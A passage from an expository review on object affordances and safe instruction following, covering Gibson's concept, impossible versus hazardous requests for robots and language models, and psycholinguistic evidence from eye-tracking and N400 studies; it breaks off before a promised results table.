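# Object Affordances and Safe Instruction Following in Language Models

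## Affordances and the kinds of instruction that go wrong

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for an agent with a given body and abilities. A chair affords sitting to an adult but not to an elephant. When people are asked to do something, they use this knowledge to work out which object the speaker means and what the speaker wants, and to notice when a request makes no sense. Robots and computer programs now take instructions in ordinary language, often using a language model to interpret them. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether these models know what objects can and cannot do, and whether a machine with that knowledge is safer. Such knowledge does not guarantee safety, because objects make harmful actions possible as readily as useful ones.

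### What an affordance is

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance". *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on visual perception, defines affordances as what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". Gibson's standard example is a seat, a surface that is horizontal, flat, extended, rigid and about knee-high. The measurements required depend on the animal. The seat must be rigid enough to bear its weight, and a seat that is knee-high for a child is too low for an adult. The elephant example comes from *Symbol Grounding and Meaning* (Glenberg and Robertson, 2000), which adds that a chair also affords protection from a snarling dog, provided the person is strong enough to lift it.

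An affordance does not come and go with what the agent wants. An apple affords eating to most people even when they are not hungry, as OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, puts it, and it never affords eating to a cat. Psychologists still disagree about whether affordances are properties of objects, in the way that fragility is a property of glass, or relations between objects and animals. For robots the dispute matters little. On either view nobody can list what an object affords without saying for whom. (Designers often use the word in a different sense, due to Donald Norman, for a person's mental picture of what a thing can do.)

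The "for whom" matters in practice. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026), a study of when robots should hold back, assumes a robot with only a camera and a gripper. If asked whether an orange smells bad, that robot cannot find out, whereas a person in the same kitchen could sniff it.

People easily confuse what an object affords with what it is for. *Canonical affordances in context* (Costall, 2012) uses the term "canonical affordance" for the use that convention assigns to an artefact. A chair is for sitting on, even while somebody is standing on it to change a light bulb. The full range of possible uses is much wider, but it has limits. A person can use an apple as a missile but cannot fly on a sheet of paper. A model that had only memorised what things are for would handle ordinary requests correctly but go wrong on unusual requests that are physically possible.

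Affordance also differs from word association, the tendency of words to appear in the same texts. Chambers, in *The role of affordances in visually situated language comprehension*, distinguishes affordances from both word associations and selectional restrictions, which limit the kinds of noun a verb accepts. A shirt can dry wet feet and a pair of glasses cannot, even though "shirt" and "glasses" are about equally associated with "dry" by Glenberg and Robertson's measure.

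An instruction can also go wrong when an object affords an action that isn't permitted. A chair on display in a museum affords sitting, but a norm keeps visitors off it. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a robot for one more plank for the floor. The robot walks outside and rips a board off the neighbour's fence. Its mistake is about property, not about what fence boards afford. Affordances and norms can't be separated completely, because some affordances depend on social arrangements. Gibson's postbox affords mailing a letter only where there is a postal system, and Costall grants the critics' point that a stranger to postboxes could not discover this by staring at one. Somebody has to explain it, and text is full of such explanations, which is one reason to expect that a language model could know a good deal about the uses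 of things it has never touched.

### Four ways to heat the soup

Take the instruction "heat the soup" and change only the vessel and the source of heat.

| Instruction | Kind | What happens if the agent goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the soup in a saucepan on the stove | Ordinary | The soup gets hot |
| Heat the soup in a clean, open tin can over a camp stove | Unusual | The soup gets hot, and so does the rim of the can |
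| Heat the soup in a colander | Impossible | The soup runs out through the holes |
| Heat the soup in a sealed jar in the microwave | Hazardous | Pressure builds up and the jar may burst |

An unusual instruction is rare or odd, but the agent can carry it out. An impossible instruction is one the agent cannot carry out because an object is missing, a stated fact is false, or the object lacks the affordance the action requires. A hazardous instruction is one the agent can carry out but that is likely to cause harm in the current situation.

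*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026), a test of robot control models, defines impossibility fairly exactly. A task is in conflict when no feasible course of action satisfies the instruction's requirements, the relevant facts of the scene, and the applicable affordances and physical limits together. Each set can be harmless alone. An instruction to hold soup in a colander, for example, requires the liquid to stay put, but the holes let it out. If the colander is lined with foil, the request is merely unusual. Other impossible tasks involve no strange use of an object. Yeke and colleagues give the examples "Give me the rubber duck" in a scene without one, and "Turn off the monitor" when the monitor is already off.

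Some instructions are possible but unclear. If the fridge holds two soups, "heat the soup" is ambiguous, so it is sensible to ask which one. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a proposed decision rule for robots that use language models, sorts instructions into clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe. These categories only partly match the soup scheme. "Unsafe" includes orders from people with no authority to give them, which is a matter of permission, and "clear" covers both the saucepan and the tin can.

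A test should distinguish instructions that are merely unusual from those that would fail or cause harm, because the easiest way for a model to look safe is to refuse anything odd. Such a model would pass a test made up of saucepans, colanders and sealed jars, but it would wrongly refuse to help a camper cook in a tin can.

The sealed jar is the hard case. The instruction's wording doesn't reveal the danger, since soup, jars and microwaves appear together in plenty of harmless kitchen advice. An affordance check also misses the danger if it tests only whether each action is possible, because the jar fits in the microwave, the door closes and the start button works. But as the soup heats, steam and warm air cannot escape, and the glass or the lid gives way, perhaps in the hands of whoever opens it. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, has the same structure throughout. Its hazard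 list rates the same action, switching on a microwave, as a severe hazard with a metal object inside and a high one with a dish sponge inside.

It is clearer to keep "affordance" for the possible action and to treat predicting its effects as a separate ability. Gibson might have found this too narrow, because he counted harms among affordances. Fire affords warming and burning, a knife affords cutting and being cut, and a piece of metal that affords grasping also affords electric shock if it carries a current. On that reading, a sealed jar in a running microwave affords bursting, and an agent that knew every affordance would know the danger. But the agent would still have to work out from the lid, the liquid and the heat that the jar could burst, and a jar standing on the counter shows no sign of this. Gibson's own examples of misperception include people who walk into closed glass doors.

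### From hearing an instruction to acting on it

An agent that receives an instruction has to find the objects the speaker means, check what can be done with them, infer what the speaker is trying to achieve, foresee what the action will cause, and then act, ask or refuse. The order can vary, since the speaker's goal often makes clear which object they meant.

Finding the objects, which roboticists call grounding, includes noticing their condition. An agent that has located the jar but not noticed the lid has grounded the instruction badly. Checking what the objects allow rules out using the colander or, in an example from Yeke and colleagues, putting a keyboard inside a cup.

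Inferring the goal lets an agent help when the literal request fails. Someone who asks for soup heated in a colander wants hot soup and has probably said the wrong word, so the agent can suggest a saucepan. With the jar, it can offer to pour the soup into a bowl. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, borrow the psychologist Herbert Clark's distinction between understanding the literal meaning of an utterance and understanding the intention behind it. They add a further stage in which the listener accepts or rejects the proposal, so a robot can understand an order and still have grounds for declining it.

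A model can fail to foresee consequences even when it has done every earlier step correctly. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. If the robot doesn't notice the cord, it has failed at grounding. If it notices the cord and pulls anyway, it has failed at a later step, either by not predicting the effect or by not limiting its movement to match the prediction. The pitcher breaks either way, so we can't tell from the breakage alone which step failed. Tsai and colleagues propose pairs of trials in which the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher stay the same, and only whether the cord is caught on the pitcher changes. The same design would work for the soup example, with the same jar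 and microwave in every trial and the lid taken off in half of them.

Some hazards take more foresight to recognize than others. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) grades videos of household dangers as perceptual (visible at a glance), physical (the viewer must understand some property of an object) or causal (the viewer must forecast a hidden state). Pressure inside a closed jar seems to be a causal hazard.

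Briggs and Scheutz list five questions that a robot should answer before accepting an order: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now, whether its social role obliges it to, and whether doing it would break a norm. In their demonstration, a person told a small walking robot at the edge of a raised surface to walk forward. The robot declined because its sonar detected no support ahead. The person promised to catch it and repeated the order, and the robot walked. Its legs afforded the step both times, but the expected result changed because the robot accepted the person's promise.

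Derner's scheme shows how the choice among acting, asking and refusing can follow from the cost of errors. Let p be the probability that an instruction is clear, and suppose the only alternative is that it is unsafe. Derner sets the cost of executing an unsafe instruction at 20. Asking costs 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe, because a person who insists may talk the robot into it. Refusing costs 4 if the instruction was clear, and the correct choices cost nothing. The expected costs are then

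- execute: 20(1 − p)
- ask: p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p
- refuse: 4p

Executing has the lowest expected loss only when p exceeds 18/19, about 95%, and refusing has the lowest when p is below 2/5. If the alternative is that the instruction is merely infeasible, executing it wrongly has a loss of 3, asking has a loss of 1 in either case, and the threshold for executing falls to 2/3. So a robot that is 90% sure should ask if its remaining doubt concerns a sealed jar, and carry on if the doubt concerns a colander. The losses are a matter of preference, and another household could choose different ones. The robot also needs a reliable estimate of p, which is much harder to obtain than the thresholds.

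### The systems and how researchers examine them

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A model trained on text alone has only descriptions of colanders to learn from. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) uses the word "red" to show why this might be a handicap. Students who know what the word means cannot define it, because they learned it from red things. Experiments are needed to find out whether the uses of objects must be learned in a similar way or whether descriptions are enough. A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so it can at least be given a picture of the colander.

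A planner is a model that turns an instruction into a sequence of named steps for a robot or program to execute, such as "pick up the jar, open the microwave, put the jar inside, press start." Language models and vision-language models can both do this, while separate software produces the movements. Named steps are useful for safety because a person or another program can read them before anything moves.

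A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements directly. It need not produce a readable plan or any other text, so refusal, which means deliberately not carrying out an instruction, is hard to tell from failure. If a VLA gets the colander instruction and its rollout (one complete attempt at the task) ends with no soup heated, the robot may have held back, or it may have reached for the soup and dropped it. Hou and colleagues call the second pattern "Failed Persistence". To look for it, they run the same model on a valid version of the task and check whether the arm approaches the same object, follows a similar path and moves with the same vigour in both rollouts.

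Software agents are language models that use other programs to take actions such as editing files, sending messages or making purchases. The actions available to them depend on their tools and access rights, much as a robot's depend on its gripper.

Behaviour is one source of evidence about what a model knows, and researchers also use measures that require no action. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to a word in its context:

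surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

A word has a surprisal of 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if the model gave it a probability of 1/1,024. Surprisal takes little compute to measure and doesn't require the model to follow instructions, but it doesn't distinguish between the reasons a word is unexpected. "Colander" may be an unexpected way to end "she heated the soup in a" because the act is impossible, and "tin can" because people seldom do it.

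Probing tests whether a piece of information can be recovered from a model's internal activity. A researcher gives the model many sentences, some describing afforded uses and others nonafforded ones, and records the numbers the model computes as it processes them. The researcher then trains a simple classifier to sort the sentences using only those numbers, and tests it on new sentences. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present inside the model, though the model may not use it when it answers a question or plans a robot's next step.

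## How people use affordances when following instructions

In the 1990s several psychologists proposed that people could learn most of what words mean from which words occur together in speech and writing. Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais built a computer method, Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), on this idea and suggested that it might explain how people acquire knowledge in general. Glenberg and Robertson thought this theory could not fully explain how people understand the uses of objects. If people judge an instruction by how strongly its words are associated, they should struggle to tell an odd use that works from one that doesn't when the words are equally unrelated in both.

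They based their doubt partly on a thought experiment adapted from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. A traveller arrives in a country whose language she cannot read, carrying only a dictionary in that language. She looks up the first word on a sign, but the definition is made up of other words she can't read. Looking those up only leads to more such words, so she never learns what the sign means. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, and Glenberg and Robertson held that a method like LSA, which relates words only to other words, cannot solve it.

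### How LSA turns texts into vectors

LSA starts with a table that counts how often each word (row) occurs in each text (column). The version Glenberg and Robertson used covered 92,409 terms and 37,651 passages from novels, newspapers and other sources. LSA takes logarithms of the counts, so that a word's tenth appearance in a text adds less than its second. It then applies singular value decomposition, which replaces the thousands of columns with a few hundred dimensions (here at most 419) chosen to preserve the strongest patterns in the table. Each word becomes a vector, a list of numbers with one for each dimension. Two words that never share a text can still get similar vectors if they appear in similar texts.

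The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator divides out their lengths. In two dimensions, for example, (3, 1) and (6, 2) point the same way and have a cosine of 1, while (3, 1) and (−1, 3) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. In practice, a cosine near 0 means two words appear in unrelated kinds of text.

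LSA represents a sentence as the average of its word vectors. Landauer and Dumais used the cosine between neighbouring sentences to measure how coherent a passage is, and it predicted readers' comprehension scores. But an average ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. Sentences that differ by one word also get nearly identical vectors, so Glenberg and Robertson compared the key words separately too.

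### Pillows of leaves and pillows of water

Their first experiment used 18 short scenarios. In one, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. Clothes are the "related" filling, because they make a comfortable enough pillow and the word is associated with "pillow" (a cosine of .24). Leaves are "afforded" because they would also work, but the word is barely associated with "pillow" (.08). Water is "nonafforded" because it wouldn't work, and its association is about as weak (.06). In another scenario, Mike is freezing in the wind and covers his face with a ski-mask, a newspaper or a matchbook. Across all the scenarios, the key words' average cosine was .25 in the related sentences and .06 in both the afforded and nonafforded ones.

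Twenty-four students rated the sentences from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). Among those who gave these ratings first, the related sentences averaged 6.10, the afforded ones 4.32 and the nonafforded ones 1.31. The students also rated how easily they could imagine each scene. Within each type of sentence, these ratings correlated with the sensibility ratings at .90 or more, whereas the LSA cosines did not reliably predict sensibility. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look because the same students gave both ratings, and a student who has just rated using a water-filled sweater as a pillow as nonsense is unlikely to rate the scene as easy to imagine.

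The second experiment used every object in both roles, to check that the nonafforded sentences hadn't been rated lower just because their objects were sillier. In one scenario, Kate is cleaning her kitchen after a party. She reaches up with a broom to get gum off a tile, which makes sense if the tile is on the ceiling but not if it is on the floor. When she kneels to scrape up beer stains, the floor tile is the sensible one. Each of the 40 students saw only one version of each scenario, so nobody could rate a sentence by comparing it with the other version. Students still rated the afforded sentences as more sensible. LSA cosines correlated at .49 with the ratings of the nonafforded sentences but did not predict the ratings of the afforded ones. Glenberg and Robertson admit that some of their nonafforded sentences can make sense in the right circumstances. For example, Kate could kneel to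 scrape a ceiling tile that somebody had already taken down.

The third experiment gave 42 students verbs made from nouns. "She booked the leg" is easy to understand after a story in which Lori's new table slopes because one leg is short, and she sees a pile of hardbacks in the corner. The same sentence is baffling after a story in which Lori, late for class and looking for a textbook, bangs her leg on a chair. "Booked" already has another meaning as a verb, but other verbs were new, such as "magazined" for swatting a fly with a rolled-up *Newsweek*.

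The table gives the average ratings and the LSA cosines between the critical sentence and its context. For the first two experiments, the ratings come from the students who judged sensibility before imaginability.

| Experiment | Afforded: rating (cosine) | Nonafforded: rating (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unusual substitutes | 4.32 (.42) | 1.31 (.43) |
| 2. Same objects in both roles | 5.34 (.31) | 2.25 (.30) |
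| 3. Existing verbs with a new meaning | 3.78 (.47) | 2.29 (.46) |
| 3. Wholly new verbs | 4.12 (.45) | 2.06 (.47) |

The students in the third experiment also paraphrased the sentences. For verbs like "booked", 96% of the paraphrases matched the intended meaning after the helpful story and 13% after the other one. The paraphrases are weaker evidence than the ratings, because the scoring produced part of this difference. Only the meaning from the helpful story counted as correct, so a student who fell back on an ordinary sense of "booked" scored zero.

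All the participants were psychology students at one American university, and the samples were small. But with differences this large, more students would hardly change the results. The small number of sentences is a bigger limitation. The researchers prepared 18 scenarios for the first experiment, 17 for the second and only six verbs of each kind for the third, all with the hypothesis in mind.

### The Indexical Hypothesis

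Glenberg and Robertson explain the results with their Indexical Hypothesis, in which a listener makes sense of a sentence in three steps. First, the listener links words and phrases to objects, either actual ones in the room or mental representations that keep some of an object's look and feel. Then the listener derives the affordances of those objects. In the last step, which Glenberg and Robertson call "meshing", the listener combines the affordances into an action that a body could carry out, with the sentence's syntax determining who does what to what. Newspapers are large and flexible enough to mesh with the goal of shielding a face from the wind, but matchbooks aren't.

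Syntax matters because the same objects can usually combine in several ways. Kaschak and Glenberg (2000), in *Constructing Meaning*, isolated its contribution with invented verbs such as "to crutch", which have no meaning of their own. Students chose between sentences such as "Lyn crutched Tom her apple" and "Lyn crutched her apple". The first has the form of "Lyn gave Tom her apple", a form that suggests something changes hands. When asked which sentence better implied that Tom got the apple, students chose the first form 80% of the time for invented verbs and 92% for ordinary ones. When asked which better implied that Lyn acted on the apple, they chose the first form about 5% of the time. This shows that grammatical form carries some meaning independently of the verb.

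But the sentence's form doesn't specify how the apple travels, so the reader needs the crutch's affordances to work that out. In a further experiment, 36 students read short stories. In one, Rachel must deliver boxes of mail that are too big for her to carry. She notices an office chair, whose four wheels are either good or missing, and then "Rachel chaired the scientist his mail". Students took 3.21 seconds on average to read sentences like this when the object suited the job, and 4.31 seconds when it didn't. With an ordinary verb ("Rachel brought the scientist his mail"), the times were 2.37 and 2.83 seconds. The hypothesis predicts the larger delay for invented verbs, because a reader can accept that Rachel "brought" the mail without knowing how. The evidence that the delays differ is a little shaky, though, because the difference was significant when Kaschak and Glenberg analysed it by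 participant but narrowly missed significance across the 12 stories.

Readers also seem to pick out the particular affordance that matters in a story. In one story Lyn uses a crutch as a bat to hit an apple, so its sturdiness matters. In another she is in a prison cell and uses the crutch to push a piece of apple to Tom through a deep crack in the wall, so its length matters. Students took 2.37 seconds to confirm the property that mattered in the story they had just read and 2.74 seconds to confirm the one that mattered in the other story. They were also slower to confirm the most familiar fact about an object, such as that a crutch can help with injuries, than the property that mattered in the story. Some of the items were badly made. In one, students read about a toy mouse and then had to judge whether a mouse can eat cheese. When Kaschak and Glenberg dropped the half of the stories with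 high error rates, the relevant property kept its advantage over the other property, but its advantage over the familiar fact became marginal.

Glenberg and Robertson concede that their hypothesis doesn't explain how people derive affordances or how meshing works, and Kaschak and Glenberg add that the three steps overlap in time. To find out when people use affordances, researchers needed a measure that could track listeners word by word as they heard a sentence.

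### Watching listeners' eyes

People tend to look at the object they think a speaker means, often before the speaker has finished. Chambers, Tanenhaus and colleagues (2002) used this tendency to study instructions about real objects on a table in *Circumscribing Referential Domains during Real-Time Language Comprehension*. Participants wore a head-mounted camera that recorded where they looked while an experimenter read out instructions such as "Pick up the cube. Now put it inside the can."

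The first experiment, with 12 people, tested the word "inside". When only one of the four possible destinations was a container, listeners' eyes were already moving towards it as the speaker finished "inside", before the noun. Eye movements lag the speech that prompts them by about 200 milliseconds, so the preposition must have been enough to direct their eyes. When three of the four destinations were containers, or when the instruction said "below" instead of "inside", listeners had to wait for the noun.

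Word meaning could still explain that, because "inside" requires a container. The second experiment, with 16 people, tested the effect of size. The table held a large can and a small can, and the cube fitted either into both or only into the large one. "Put the cube inside the can" is a strange instruction when both cans are suitable, but it is clear if listeners have already ruled out the small can as too small. Listeners began their final look towards the right can an average of 453 milliseconds after the start of the word "can" when the cube fitted only one can, and 542 milliseconds after it when the cube fitted both. In comparable trials with just one can on the table, the time was 412 milliseconds, which was not reliably different from 453. The can that was too small seems to have distracted listeners very little, if at all.

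Listeners combined the sizes of the objects with the difference between "a" and "the". With "a can", they settled on a destination sooner when both cans were large enough for the cube, which is when "a can" is the natural thing to say. "The can" produced the opposite pattern. If listeners had just been looking for anywhere the cube could go, paying little attention to the wording, the two phrases should have produced the same pattern. Chambers and colleagues could not entirely exclude a rapid second stage, in which listeners first consider every container and turn to size only when "the" fails to single one out. The comparison with the one-can trials counts against that possibility, but it came from filler items and not from the planned design.

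Affordances can change how listeners divide a sentence into phrases. Chambers, Tanenhaus and Magnuson (2004), in *Actions and affordances in syntactic ambiguity resolution*, used instructions such as "Pour the egg in the bowl over the flour". Before listeners hear "over the flour", "in the bowl" could identify either which egg to pour or where to pour it. The display contained two eggs, one of them already in a bowl, along with an empty bowl and some flour. When both eggs were liquid, listeners took "in the bowl" as identifying which egg to pour. When the egg outside the bowl was solid, only the other egg could be poured, so listeners didn't need "in the bowl" to identify it. They then tended to mistake the phrase for the destination and looked at the empty bowl until they heard "over the flour".

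In that example, the verb "pour" alone might determine the interpretation, because it calls for a liquid. The second experiment therefore kept the verb the same and varied what the listener could do. Participants could move either of two similar objects with their bare hands, but only one of them with a hook. When they had the hook, they were more likely to misread the ambiguous phrase as a destination. A list of each object's typical uses would not predict this difference, because the words and objects were the same in both conditions.

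The eye-tracking experiments also rely on listeners' normal assumption, noted by Chambers and colleagues, that an instructed action is possible and the necessary objects are present. A question such as "Is it possible to put the cube inside the can?" does not carry this assumption. In a preliminary test with such questions, the size of the cube did not seem to narrow listeners' attention at first, but many of them answered before moving their eyes, which prevented a proper comparison.

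In the cube experiment, the listeners' assumption was always correct, because at least one can was large enough on every critical trial. The results therefore show people using affordances to choose between objects, but not how people discover that none of the objects is suitable. A robot with only the first ability might try to force the cube into the larger of two cans that were both too small.

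### Knowledge or bodily simulation?

Glenberg and Robertson claimed much more than that affordances matter. They argued that people understand a sentence by simulating the action it describes, using the systems for perception and movement, and that no theory based on abstract symbols could explain this understanding. The rival account is that people work out the answer from the many general facts they know about newspapers, wind and faces, however those facts are stored.

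They had anticipated this objection and replied that few people have ever used a newspaper as a scarf, that nobody given "face" in a word-association test would answer "newspaper", and that the low LSA cosines indicate that the two words seldom occur in similar texts. These points suggest that people had not stored this particular use, but they are weak evidence against people having inferred it from facts such as that newspapers are wide, thin and flexible.

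They had a different argument against inference, which was that facts can be used to justify too much. A matchbook is made of cardboard, cardboard can be recycled into newsprint, and newsprint can cover a face. A system with enough facts and time would find this chain and judge the matchbook sentence sensible, whereas people don't. This is a good objection to a system that accepts any chain, but somebody who imagines scenes could also imagine a recycling plant. Whether people think with images or facts, both accounts have to explain how they limit their thinking to what is relevant to Mike's immediate need in a freezing street.

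Burgess (2000) defended the vector models in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models*. He objected that Glenberg and Robertson had tested the models without giving them suitable experience, an allowance they had made for their human participants. He also argued that a model of how word meanings are represented should not be judged on how meanings are processed. Glenberg and Robertson answered the first objection by saying that their students had no experience of leaf-filled sweaters either. The second objection is stronger, and one of their own examples supports it. After a sentence introducing classical conditioning, LSA gave a cosine of .36 to a continuation about pairing "two types of stimuli" and .38 to one about pairing "two types of Pavlov". The Pavlov sentence is nonsense for reasons unrelated to bodies. LSA's scores don't reflect this because averaging vectors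 is a poor way to combine words, and the same weakness could explain its failure with leaves and water. Researchers have since repeated the test with language models, which do take word order into account.

More direct evidence for simulation would show that the body's action systems are active during comprehension. *Episodic affordances contribute to language comprehension* (Glenberg, Becker and colleagues, 2009) reported four experiments in which people pressed a key to judge whether a sentence described a normal object ("The apple has a stem") or an odd one ("The apple has an antenna"). They pressed the "normal" key faster when it was on the same side as the actual apple, even after the experimenters had taken the objects away. Knowing where an object was, and so how to reach for it, evidently affected the response. It is less clear whether it affected understanding of the sentence, because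 readers might think of reaching only after they have understood "apple".

The best-known result of this kind failed to replicate. In 2002 Glenberg and Kaschak reported the action-sentence compatibility effect, in which people judge a sentence such as "Art gave you the pen" faster when they respond by moving a hand towards the body, the direction in which the pen travels. Eighteen laboratories later ran a preregistered version of the experiment, and none found a reliable effect. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021), which Glenberg and Kaschak both co-wrote, reports the results. They don't affect the sensibility ratings or the eye-tracking results, which don't depend on the direction of a hand movement, but they remove a main support for the claim that understanding a sentence involves rehearsing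 its action.

The findings also do not entail the claim. Mahon (2015), in *Response to Glenberg*, argues that what a concept is about does not determine the format in which the mind stores it, so knowledge about pouring need not be stored as a pouring movement. A computer program could store the widths of the cube and both cans in a table and point a camera at whichever can was wide enough. It would skip the small can, as the listeners did, without simulating anything. Chambers and colleagues agree with Glenberg that affordances belong in a theory of language, but they too think that listeners draw on fairly stable knowledge from past encounters with objects, as well as on what they see.

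## How people notice that something does not make sense

The listeners in the cube experiment never received an impossible instruction. Most of what psychologists know about how people detect nonsense comes from studies of readers, not of people following instructions. In these studies, an experimenter puts an out-of-place word in an otherwise ordinary sentence and measures the reader's reaction.

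### Ratings, reading times and brain responses

Sensibility ratings, such as those Glenberg and Robertson collected, record readers' considered judgments after they have finished a sentence. The ratings can't show when a reader first had trouble, or whether the reader would have noticed anything without being asked.

Reading times give a closer measure of when people notice a problem. *Effects of world knowledge on the prediction of upcoming verbs* describes an eye-tracking experiment by Warren and McConnell in which people read about a man who used a strainer to drain spaghetti, a blow-dryer to dry it, or a photo to blackmail it. Readers' first look at the word "spaghetti" lasted longer in the blackmail version. The blow-dryer version, which is strange but possible, affected reading somewhat later. Warren and McConnell concluded that readers give priority to the kinds of noun a verb accepts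 over other knowledge of the world. But readers may have reacted sooner to the blackmail version because blackmailing spaghetti is much stranger than blow-drying it.

A third method records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp while sentences appear one word at a time. The response to a single word is too small to distinguish from background noise, so researchers average over many sentences of the same type. The average trace shows a negative dip, called the N400, between about 250 and 550 milliseconds after a word appears, with its low point near 400. Nearly every word produces an N400, and its size depends on how well the word fits the sentence. In the classic example, a man spreads his warm bread with either butter or socks, and "socks" produces the larger N400. *Category Mistakes Electrified* points out that printing a word in a larger font typically does not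 have this effect, so the N400 is not a response to every kind of surprise.

Researchers disagree about whether the N400 reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from memory or of fitting that meaning into the sentence. Either way, a large N400 does not by itself mean that the person has thought "that can't be right". Some odd sentences also produce the P600, a later positive wave that peaks about 600 milliseconds after the word. Researchers first associated it with grammatical errors.

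### Paddling with Frisbees

In 2007 Dorothee Chwilla, Herman Kolk and Constance Vissers used the N400 to study objects in unfamiliar roles. Their readers saw sentences such as "They let the canoe into the water and paddled with Frisbees", or the same sentence with "pullovers". Both uses are unusual, but a Frisbee is stiff enough to push water and a pullover isn't. The afforded uses produced a smaller N400 than the nonafforded ones. This difference had the same timing and shape as the one between butter and socks, so Chwilla and colleagues argued that readers take in affordances as easily as word meanings. Ten years later, *The Time-Course of Sentence Meaning Composition* (2017) reported a second brain-recording study of affordances in sentences and described theirs as the only earlier one known.

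This second experiment tested whether a story can give an object a new use. Italian speakers read 160 very short stories, 40 of each of four types. In one story, a woman uses a funnel either to pour water into a container or to hang up her coat. After a neutral introduction, "hang" produced a larger N400 than "pour". In the other introduction, somebody has glued the funnel to the wall, and the woman wants to hang up her coat. This introduction made the N400 smaller for "hang" and larger for "pour", reversing the difference. Readers seem to have taken into account within half a second that a glued funnel can't easily be carried to a container.

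The introductions and test sentences were about equally related in all four types of story, as measured by LSA, so overlap in vocabulary does not obviously explain the reversal. But an LSA score for a whole passage can fail to show a link between two particular words. A reader who has just learned that the woman wants to hang up her coat can expect the word "hang" without thinking much about what a funnel on a wall can be used for.

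Plain facts about the world affect the N400 as quickly as word meanings do. Most Dutch people know that Dutch trains are yellow. In a 2004 experiment, Dutch readers saw sentences that called the trains yellow, white or sour. On some theories, readers should reject "sour" first, because a train could hardly be sour, and check the colour afterwards. Both wrong words enlarged the N400, starting at about the same time, though "sour" had a slightly larger effect. In a follow-up, Hald (2007) found that the preceding story and general knowledge both influence the N400, and neither overrides the other.

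Other experiments gave mixed results on how much a story can change what readers accept as sensible. After a cartoon-like story about an amorous peanut, readers had less trouble with the peanut being in love than with it being salted. In a Harry Potter story, however, they still had more trouble with using a book to teach some tough bread than with using a microwave to heat it. Peanuts cannot fall in love, so the peanut result matters for interpreting all this work. The N400 reflects how well a word fits what the reader has in mind, and physical possibility is only one influence on that fit.

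### Useless words that seem to fit

If the N400 depends on fit, a word that belongs to the scene but makes the sentence impossible should produce a smaller N400 than an unrelated word. Metusalem, Kutas and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Generalized Event Knowledge Activation During Online Language Comprehension*, with 30 students and 72 scenarios. In one scenario, a blizzard has closed the schools and some children spend the day outside building a big "snowman", "jacket" (related to the scene) or "towel" (unrelated). To find words like "jacket", the researchers had asked other students to name people or things likely to be present in each scene. They then shuffled these words among the scenarios, so that each word was related in one scenario and unrelated in another. Words like "snowman" produced the smallest N400, unrelated words produced the largest, and words like "jacket" fell in between.

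In another of their scenarios, a visitor to a museum exhibition waits in a long "line", "painting" or "toothbrush", depending on the version. Nobody can wait in a painting or a toothbrush, but readers processed "painting" more easily. The example comes from *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models on similar sentences. The advantage for "painting" depends on the scene. It disappeared in a later experiment when Metusalem and colleagues removed the two opening sentences, according to *Activating words beyond the unfolding sentence* (Hintz, Meyer and Huettig, 2020).

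Metusalem and colleagues take this to mean that readers picture the event in detail, including the jackets. Rabs, Delogu and colleagues (2022), in *Situational expectancy or association?*, point out that a simpler mechanism could explain the result. The opening sentences also contain words associated with the related word, which might make it easier to process even if readers don't picture the event. To separate the two explanations, they wrote stories that mention an event that doesn't happen. In one story, Kathy plays Monopoly, counts her money and buys either Boardwalk or cotton candy. One version says she plays "instead of going to the annual fair". Cotton candy is the wrong purchase in both versions, and it produced a larger N400 than Boardwalk in both. But the difference was smaller when the story had mentioned the fair. A second experiment, which mentioned the fair after the game instead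 of before it, gave the same result. The N400 therefore depends both on what readers expect to happen and on associations with words they have already read.

An anomalous word may not enlarge the N400 if it is closely associated with its context. Rabs and colleagues describe an experiment in which John leaves a restaurant and soon opens the menu. "Menu" caused no more difficulty there than when John had just entered the restaurant, but it did cause more difficulty when he had entered an apartment. Brouwer (2016) reports in *A Neurocomputational Model of the N400 and the P600 in Language Processing* that the Dutch equivalent of "the javelin threw the athletes" also fails to enlarge the N400. It does enlarge the P600, so the brain can still respond to the absurdity, but later.

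By the same reasoning, "heat the soup in a colander" should seem less odd at first than "heat the soup in a bookcase", although neither object can hold soup. A colander is a kitchen utensil, and a person might well pick up the wrong utensil while cooking.

### Impossible, or only very unlikely?

Vega-Mendoza, Pickering and Nieuwland (2021), in *Concurrent use of animacy and event-knowledge during comprehension*, separately varied whether a sentence's ending was possible and whether it was related to the rest of the sentence. Each of their 155 sentences had five endings. For example, "The prescription for the mental disorder was written by the psychiatrist" could also end with "schizophrenic", "guard", "pill" or "fence". A guard could physically write a prescription, but a pill or a fence can't write anything. The researchers analysed data from 40 people, who judged after each sentence whether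 it was plausible. The table gives the averages for each type of ending, with the N400 shown as the increase in microvolts (millionths of a volt) over the plausible ending.

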